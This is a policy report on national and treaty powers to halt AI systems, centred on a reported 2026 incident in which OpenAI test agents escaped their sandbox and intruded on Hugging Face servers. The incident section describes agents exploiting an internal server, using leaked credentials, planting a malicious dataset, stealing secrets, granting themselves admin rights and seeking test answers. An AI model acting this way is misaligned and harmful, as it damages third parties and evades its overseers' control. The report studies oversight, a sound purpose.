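Under British law, an inspector can enter a site at any time if the situation may be dangerous, call on the police if serious obstruction seems likely, and bring anyone the regulator has authorised, including outside specialists. The Health and Safety Executive's *Guidance for other people to accompany enforcement officers on site* advises local regulators to arrange this authorisation beforehand. Without it, a specialist has no right of entry, which the guidance warns could cause delays in an emergency.

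People authorised to accompany an inspector may give only limited help. If a foreign engineer needs to take samples or question staff under legal powers, the regulator should first appoint the engineer as an inspector, possibly with only some of an inspector's powers. Otherwise, a court may be reluctant to accept the evidence the engineer collects.

American rules are stricter about who can get near the pathogens. Anyone with access to select agents needs government approval, which follows a security check and lasts up to three years. According to the eCFR, a laboratory can ask officials to speed up the check in a public health emergency or for a short visit by a prominent researcher. People without approval can do some maintenance under constant escort, so a foreign engineer might be able to test an exhaust filter that way. US law also bars access for nationals of countries that the government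 lists as sponsors of terrorism, which limits which staff an international body could send.

Governments could solve most of these problems by approving a list of named foreign experts each year. After an alarm, the international body would choose a team from the list, and the national inspector would use existing powers to bring the team into the facility. The foreign engineer would measure the airflow, and the inspector would sign any halt order. The company would receive the order from a regulator it already knew and could appeal in its own country as usual.

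This arrangement still depends on the inspector's judgment, because a British prohibition notice is valid only if the inspector believes there is a serious risk. An international body could not tell a doubtful inspector to sign one unless Parliament made the international team's finding a separate ground for a notice. Until then, the team's engineer would have to persuade the inspector, which should be easier when both can see the same instrument readings.

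## National powers to switch off AI systems

Few governments can order an AI company to stop work the way an inspector can stop a laboratory. This became a political problem in July 2026, when AI models at OpenAI broke out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The two companies ended the breach themselves and later published detailed accounts of it. Two days after OpenAI's first statement, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would let the government order a shutdown.

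### Who noticed the breach, and who stopped it

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which choose and carry out their own steps, inside a sandbox (a test environment with no direct internet access). It had also switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the breach, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part.

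The agents could fetch software only through an internal server called Artifactory. They found previously unknown flaws in it, used them to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They then found Hugging Face users' leaked login details online and uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers run the agents' commands. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said publicly that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

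Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last attack comes from Hugging Face's timeline, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI alarm detects agents scanning its research network; on-call staff trace this to the test and advise that the run need not stop |
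| 5 July | Artifactory has crashed; OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of it, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The attack ends after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose AI was behind it |
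| 19 July, 12:03 | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down the prototype's whole model family |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Hugging Face stopped the attack about 46 hours after the agents first ran a command on its servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an alarm system that uses AI to pick out real threats from security data. Its investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to their report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

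OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the alarm on 19 July, almost six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took over a machine outside their sandbox. They also solved a test problem three minutes before staff intervened.

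The longer delay lasted 22 days, starting with the alarm on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The staff's decision is understandable, because agents scanning a network during a hacking test look much like agents doing what their testers asked. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

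### What has to be switched off

Cutting power to a data centre is usually a poor first step. Batteries and diesel generators take over when the grid supply is lost, so somebody has to shut those down too. A sudden cut also erases the computers' working memory, which may contain evidence, and stops the work of every other customer in the building. Unlike a reactor, though, a computer stops producing heat once it is off, so operators can safely cut the power after saving what they need.

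It is better to start with network access. Cutting it keeps agents away from outside systems and keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, inside the building. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the building's connection carries 10 gigabits a second. Copying them out would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. A response that took five and a half hours would be far too late.

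Staff must then find every running copy. A popular model runs as many copies at once, often in several data centres, so closing one building may only slow it down. OpenAI had to search even its own research systems. On 20 July its staff removed six software containers and 22 administrator accounts that the models had created, and disabled 311 folders that agents had used to pass messages. They still missed the version that turned up on 29 July.

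Anyone who holds the stored weights can start the model again. OpenAI moved the prototype's weights to restricted storage and began encrypting them with new keys. Deleting them would have prevented a restart, but investigators may need the model to understand why it behaved as it did.

A shutdown also has to remove whatever the agents left on other companies' computers. At Hugging Face, they had installed a script that checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds. It could have kept checking even if OpenAI had closed its data centre. Inside OpenAI on 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to make themselves administrators. Bringing an AI system to a safe state therefore requires changing passwords and rebuilding machines, some of which belong to companies that the halt order doesn't cover.

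The hardest part of a shutdown may be dealing with the services that depend on the model. If hospitals or banks use it, switching it off could cause some of the harm the shutdown was meant to prevent. Companies may also need AI to defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code. It had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own machines. A government order that switched off a leading model could leave other companies in the same position during an attack.

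*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. It found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and warned that containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. OpenAI's decision of 27 June closely fits the first finding. Its staff had an alarm and a correct explanation for it, but apparently no rule requiring them to stop the run. OpenAI is now writing rules that link the severity of an incident to a response, and deciding who may pause a model.

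Somani and colleagues recommend that developers rehearse their responses and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. Since then, Gruetzemacher (2026) has proposed a framework for containing a system that already operates outside human control, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has set out a graded scale of warnings. The breach would be hard to place on that scale. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, but the breach came from a test. Level 4 includes measurable harm, which the breach did cause.

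### Two laws and two proposals

| | US AI Kill Switch Act | British "last-resort" amendment | EU AI Act | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Bill in committee | Proposed in June 2026 | In force; enforcement powers usable since August 2026 | In force; used in June 2026 |
| Trigger | An incident such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has compromised a network and poses a catastrophic risk | A breach of the Act, or serious concern about a systemic risk | A judgement about national security or foreign policy |
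| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State | European Commission | Commerce Department |
| Order | Anything from suspending an account to full shutdown | Shut down an AI system or a whole data centre | Reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Do not export without a licence |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Prosecution; the minister can also close premises | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches |
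| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours, or to a federal appeals court within 60 days | High Court, which can order compensation | EU courts | Very limited |
| End date | None | None | None | None fixed |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary would consult the Commerce Department and the head of U.S. intelligence before giving an order. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check, visiting the site if necessary. The company could appeal to the Secretary, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, and an appeal left unanswered for five days would be treated as denied.

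*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower. The Secretary must find that an incident "has occurred", so officials could not order a halt only because they expected an incident. In some cases they could still act before anyone got hurt, because an AI system hiding what it is doing from a monitor would count as an incident.

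The fine's effect would depend on the company's size. The smallest company the bill covers would earn $500 million a year from its AI, or about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would quickly ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose about a seventh of its revenue and might keep going for a while if it thought a rival was about to overtake it.

Democratic Representative Ted Lieu wants to pass an AI kill switch bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If it fails, he can try again from a stronger position because he is about to join the House Democratic leadership. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says kill switches have support in both parties, but divided government will probably make the scope and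 timing of any law uncertain.

The British proposal predates the breach. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had tabled it by 3 June with support from several parties. It is the only one of the four that would make companies rehearse a shutdown, and it would require them to investigate an incident before they reopened. The minister would have to explain any order to Parliament within seven days. The offence covers operators who fail to meet requirements such as installing equipment and holding exercises, but ministers would have to add a duty to obey the order itself.

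Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called for a similar power in the House of Lords in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government resisted, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq, *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*). On 19 October it proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. MPs were voting on the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November (Ayes and Noes, 2026, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)*).

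Of the laws in force, the EU's AI Act comes closest to an international power to halt AI, because the Commission can give companies orders directly. Article 93 lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the procedure does not suit an emergency, because the Commission normally has to evaluate a model before it can demand that the provider reduce a systemic risk, and it may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. A withdrawal also applies only to the European market, so the same model could keep running in California.

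The United States has used export law to halt access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had advanced hacking abilities. The models returned on 1 July. Export law controls which foreigners may receive a technology, including foreigners inside the United States, so a company that sells access online may find it easier to withdraw a model from everyone than to check each user's nationality. Lieu's office reasonably calls this use of the law awkward. It worked quickly, but the law has no test for an AI emergency, and Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual court review.

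### Would these powers have reached the breach?

The AI Kill Switch Act might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began during a test and involved an unreleased model.

The bill defines red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) as taking place in a "controlled environment". A government lawyer could argue that the agents left that environment when they reached the internet, so their actions at Hugging Face were no longer part of the test. OpenAI could answer that the test was still running and that the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could settle the dispute by ending the exemption whenever a system acts on computers outside the test.

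The fact that OpenAI's prototype was unreleased is probably a smaller obstacle. The bill defines a covered system only as one whose computing power cost more than $100 million. Offering the technology to others and having $500 million in revenue from the previous year are conditions for a covered company. If officials applied those conditions to one model at a time, the law could not cover any model in its first year on sale, because it would have earned nothing the year before. It makes more sense to apply them to a company's AI products as a whole. The prototype would then be covered if it had cost enough to develop, and GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale anyway.

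The other three powers have a similar gap because they regulate AI as a product, and an agent can do damage before its developer has anything to sell. The British amendment covers AI that a data centre makes available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which would exclude an internal prototype. The EU's Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Export controls do not stop an American company's American staff from running a model in their own building.

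The American bill could also fail because it gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Even if OpenAI had treated the alarm of 27 June as an incident, it could have waited until 12 July to tell the government, and by then the agents were already running commands at Hugging Face.

### Who should hold the switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He says that the models in the breach did what OpenAI had directed them to do, and that the government is very unlikely to use such a power fast enough to stop an intrusion and more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to only meet the government's minimum standard when they might otherwise have competed on safety. American law does not bind Chinese developers, so he fears the bill would hold back only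 American ones.

Thierer is especially worried about a government switch for a technology that people use to communicate, which he thinks could threaten free speech. Similar fears helped defeat a proposal for an "internet kill switch" in 2010. The bill's safeguards against this danger are weak. It provides for a report to Congress and court review, but an order would stay in force until the Secretary lifted it or a judge intervened.

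The sponsors reply that no law now requires developers to be able to shut down their systems, and that the government needs a clear procedure because it has already had to improvise with export law. Nathaniel Moran, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, says AI will and should keep advancing, but people must remain able to control it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argues that a reliable way to stop AI systems would let companies move faster because customers would trust them with riskier work.

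The July timeline supports Thierer's argument about speed. Hugging Face cut off the agents without help from any regulator, and three government departments probably could not have conferred and issued an order much sooner. His point about China also has merit, but it supports an international agreement as much as it supports having no rule.

But Thierer's argument assumes that a company will use its own switch when it needs to. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, would also leave the switch with the companies, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). On 27 June OpenAI had a switch and decided not to use it. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said that a switch is "not enough" and that the industry should concentrate on continuous automated monitoring. Monitoring raised the alarm that day, but the staff judged that the run could continue. An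 official with the power to overrule them would first have needed to know about the alarm, so a duty to report such alarms within hours might be more useful than the power to order a shutdown.

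## Proposed treaties that would halt AI research

A national kill switch reaches only the companies that one government controls, so a developer abroad could carry on. Several groups have therefore drafted treaties that would stop dangerous AI work in every country at once. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would probably end in catastrophe if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles and the reasons for each. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign it and offer it as a goal to build towards.

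### A standing ban with emergency powers

Most of the halt would come from rules that apply even without an emergency. The draft treaty would ban every training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (single calculations), a limit that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, before they could start. Members would also have to move any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, into declared data centres that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

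A fixed number is a clear but crude trigger. It is clear because nobody has to decide whether an emergency exists, as the WHO's Director-General must. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Two bodies would run the agreement. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work.

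| Power | Article | Who decides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the training limit, the chip limit or the research ban at once | III | Director-General | Lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves |
| Pause a training run, or a whole class of runs | IV | Technical body | Either Council member can veto |
| Halt production of chips that nobody can track | VI | Technical body | Either Council member can veto |
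| Power off chips whose use nobody can verify | VII | Technical body | Either Council member can veto |
| Inspect a suspected site | X | Council, by consensus | 20 inspections a year in each country |
| Disable a site by force | XII | Any member state | Council reviews the action afterwards |

The pause order in Article IV is the draft's clearest halt order. The technical body could issue one if its monitoring showed "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", and the order would last until the body thought it safe to continue. However, it covers only training. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the company was testing a model it had already trained. To prevent that breach, the draft would have had to make it illegal to train such a model at all.

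The Director-General alone could use the emergency power to issue what would in effect be a worldwide halt order. If a laboratory found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, the Director-General could cut the computing limit tenfold the same day, and members would have to stop training runs that had been legal that morning. The change would last thirty days, and either the United States or China could then end it by refusing to approve it. It is less clear whether either could veto it sooner, because the draft gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for emergencies.

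The power over chip production matters most in Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. China does not recognise Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty as one. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which also includes the United States as a party.

### Why the draft bans research too

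Limits on computing would lose their effect if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years of such progress, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model that now needs

3⁵ × 10²⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations,

or 243 times the limit. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring them would be both intrusive and perhaps impossible.

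Article VIII would restrict research on four subjects: much better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, host, teach or publish. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

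A research ban is much harder to enforce than a pause in training, because outsiders can't see whether a mathematician has stopped working on a problem. Each member would need a national agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But tens of thousands of people attend the main AI conferences, and a small team with a new idea might need little equipment.

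Scientists have accepted limits like these before. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed not to carry out certain dangerous gene-splicing experiments, though the agreement was voluntary. American law treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. The Supreme Court might have decided in 1979 whether this violates free speech, but the government dropped the case. A law against publishing AI research would probably face the same free speech challenge.

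### A suspected site in a small country

Suppose an engineer in a small member state notices a warehouse using as much electricity as a town. The engineer reports it to the technical body, which must accept anonymous reports. If the government retaliates, other members must offer the engineer asylum. The warehouse holds 10,000 H100 chips, which makes it about the smallest site that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find on their own.

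At half its top speed, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the whole site performs 10¹⁹. It would reach the legal limit in

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 100,000 seconds,

or about 28 hours.

A worried neighbouring country could begin with the dispute procedure in Article XI. The host country would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then approved a challenge inspection at once, the host would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. In those six days the site could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is five times the treaty's limit and more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025.

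The neighbour could also skip the dispute procedure and ask for an inspection immediately. In 24 hours the site would perform about 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the limit. This route would be fast enough only if the run had just begun and Washington and Beijing agreed within a few hours.

Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site during the wait. The chemical weapons rules that inspired Article X do not fully allow this. The draft has no such rule for the building's internet connection, although someone can copy a model out through it in minutes. The host must also approve the inspectors, so it could delay the inspection by rejecting names unless it had already accepted a list.

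The inspectors would have no power to stop an illegal run. The host government would have to halt any it discovered, and could let the run resume only with the technical body's approval. If the host refused, the Council could demand that it give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

A small state would find the inspection hard to resist because it would have no vote on the Council. But if the warehouse belonged to an American company, or the host state was a close partner of China, the American or Chinese government could block the inspection by withholding its consent.

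### A suspected site in the United States or China

If China suspected a secret training run in Texas, it could request the same inspection. The United States could refuse, because Council decisions need consensus and the draft, unlike the OPCW's rules, does not exclude the accused state from the vote. If the technical body ordered a pause or told the operator to power off the chips, the United States could veto that as well, and China could do the same for a site in Sichuan.

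At declared sites, a run needs two signatures to start, so China could block an American run by having its inspector withhold approval. But once the run was under way, only the technical body could pause it, and the United States could veto the pause. Letting either inspector withdraw approval during a run would close this gap.

For secret sites, the simplest fix would be to bar the accused state from voting. On a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone, and the cap of 20 inspections a year would protect the accused state from harassment. The New START nuclear arms treaty of 2010 worked similarly, letting the United States and Russia inspect each other's bases up to 18 times a year without the other's approval for each visit. The MIRI draft sets a quota but gives no state the right to inspect without approval.

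An earlier draft had a fifteen-member council made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could approve an inspection, so the other members could have sent inspectors into either superpower. The newer draft is weaker against the two countries that matter most, but they are much more likely to join a body they control.

China could still act without the Council. It could monitor the Texas site by satellite (members promise not to obstruct such monitoring), impose sanctions, or leave the treaty after giving twelve months' notice. Its only other option would be the last resort in Article XII, which would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

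### Self-defence before an attack

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or another actor is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in urgent cases, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The attacker must publicly explain its target, say what would make it stop, limit civilian harm and not occupy territory. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews each action only afterwards, and because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

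The threshold for force is low enough that a university could cross it. Under Article II, an unauthorised run above the limit counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. If an hour on one H100 costs $2.50, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $700,000, which a university could afford. A strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the state planning it would be the first to judge whether it was.

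Scher and colleagues base this power on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read strictly, this means a state must wait until it is attacked. Many governments and lawyers also accept the use of force against an imminent attack, citing the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837. In that dispute, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

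A training run fits neither version of self-defence well. The International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that even arming rebels in another country is not an armed attack. A company training a model has attacked nobody, and if the model later escaped, that might be an accident. The nearest precedent also counts against the draft treaty. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, it argued that it was defending itself against a future nuclear weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

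A better argument for Article XII is that states may have no later chance to act. If a finished superintelligence could defeat every army, a state that waited for the attack would have no defence left. Some lawyers count the last chance to prevent an attack as part of what makes a threat imminent. But Israel made a similar argument for bombing the Osirak reactor before it held radioactive fuel, and a government can use the same reasoning against almost any rival's weapons programme.

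Members of the agreement could instead rely on consent, since a state may allow foreign forces to act on its territory. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide and other grave crimes, but only after an assembly of all members decides to do so. Article XII, by contrast, lets one government act alone, and Cyprus shows the danger of that. Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to act there under a 1960 treaty. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still on the island.

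Consent cannot justify action against states that never joined the treaty, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of non-members, and the UN Charter prevails over any agreement that conflicts with it. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents. Those attacks show that governments do use force against such programmes, but they do not establish that it is legal. Security Council authorisation under Chapter VII would be a much safer legal basis. If the United States and China already led the coalition, only Russia, Britain and France could still veto authorisation.

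MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict by giving frightened governments other steps to take before using force. This is a fair point, because a government that expected a rival's AI to kill its people might attack with or without a treaty. The draft agreement would help more if its inspections could reach the rival.

### Other ways to share the switch

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler treaty based on a worldwide cap on the computing used to train a model. Members would write and test emergency response plans, and negotiate over an international agency to enforce the cap. In the meantime, each government would keep its own power to order shutdowns. Testing the plans would be useful even without an agency, given how OpenAI's staff handled their first alarm in June 2026.

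The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would let development continue until there was a specific reason to stop it. Above a computing threshold, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and management, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty would probably be easier to accept than a ban lasting decades. But a national institute would be judging companies that its own government wants to succeed, and the US nuclear regulator's hesitation over Davis-Besse shows how hard that can be. Most institutes would also need new legal powers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can offer to test companies' models but cannot order them to stop development.

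A third proposal would put all advanced AI development in one international laboratory and ban it everywhere else. Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed this in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Like the atomic authority proposed in 1946, it could stop its own work at once but would have an interest in continuing. Scher and colleagues object that nobody, including an international body, yet knows how to make superintelligence safe.

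The most direct answer to the veto problem is to let each country shut down the other's computers. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues describe "mutual killswitches" inside large groups of chips that would let the United States or China do this permanently. In a milder version, chips would need regular approval from several governments and would stop running if any one of them withheld it. Members could also put their data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

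With a key, China would not need a Council vote to stop the run in Texas, but either side could also cause a shutdown for a bad reason. Suppose each government had a 2 per cent chance per year of using its key by mistake or in an unrelated quarrel, or of losing it to a hacker. Over ten years, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

That is too high for a permanent shutdown, but it might be tolerable for a two-day lock that both sides could then lift. The technology is also not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a hostile government would take two to five years to develop.

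### The case for a halt, and the case against

Scher and colleagues argue mainly from the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Regulators would not accept such odds from a nuclear plant. A country that stopped alone would gain little, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the most advanced Chinese company would catch up with American ones in about six months.

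Supporters also think that treaty members could check whether others were obeying. Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that advanced AI depends on chips from a few companies and on data centres that satellites can see. Researchers have already used freely available images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti warns that such checks may work for only a few years, because better algorithms and smaller chips could make these projects easy to hide.

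People who think the danger is remote will object that a halt sacrifices too much. Scher and colleagues list many of the drawbacks: lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and investors, leaks of secrets to inspectors, and the end of the American lead. Others share the fear but would halt research later. Safety research often requires powerful models, so a ban could slow the work that a halt is meant to allow time for. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can tell in advance which model will be the dangerous one, and that treaty members could exempt safety tests from the limits.

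A system that tracks chips and interviews scientists could also serve a repressive government. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would give unmatched power to perhaps one to ten people. That argument supports choosing their agreement over an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't justify leaving nearly every country without a vote.

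The draft may already be out of date in one respect. It mostly limits the training of new models and lets people keep using existing ones, because in 2025 those did not seem able to do much AI research. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI development might soon need little or no human involvement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If he is right, a halt would also have to restrict what existing models do. Scher and colleagues concede that this would take more invasive controls.

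### What governments want

The United States and China, which would run MIRI's Council, do not support anything like it. Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China is more open to international oversight, but within the UN. A Chinese spokesperson also criticised "closed, exclusive groupings" in the field (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). A two-member council that could veto everyone else's research would be hard to reconcile with that position.

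In September, US and Chinese negotiators discussed a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in mid-November that it was not yet working. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. MIRI's plan for reaching its proposed agreement starts with public pledges and secure channels between officials, so even its early steps are incomplete.

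At the UN in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Neither the declaration nor his speech gave anyone the power to halt AI research.

Alex Sobel, the British MP behind the "last-resort" amendment, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it and had published a version earlier in the year. That version, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would make building superintelligence a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It would also let a minister order a company to stop work for up to six months if an AI system's ability in an area such as hacking was approaching a level that endangered national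 security. The company need not have broken any rule, so the minister could act on a forecast, which the American kill-switch bill would not allow. The minister could renew the order after giving Parliament reasons.

The draft bill would also oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and enforcement. Its criminal offences cover only work that takes place at least partly in Britain. However, ministers would have to plan for someone building a superintelligence abroad, set out the armed forces' role in that plan, and rehearse it every six months. The bill does not itself authorise an attack on a foreign site.

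More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the "right approach", though it is considering narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support. Parliament had scheduled the first full debate for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

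A similar American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is in committee. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would pause the training of models above 10²⁵ operations, ten times the MIRI limit, until a federal safety review was in place, and would ban superintelligence permanently. A new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence someone had built, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can veto the bill.

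Andy Burnham has chosen a milder international plan. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and he wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. The compact would commit countries to human control of AI, public benefit, prompt reports of incidents and independent checks on developers. 10 Downing Street describes human control as including the ability to "step in" when a system goes wrong, but the plan does not yet give any international body the power to do so.

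## How emergency powers grow and become permanent

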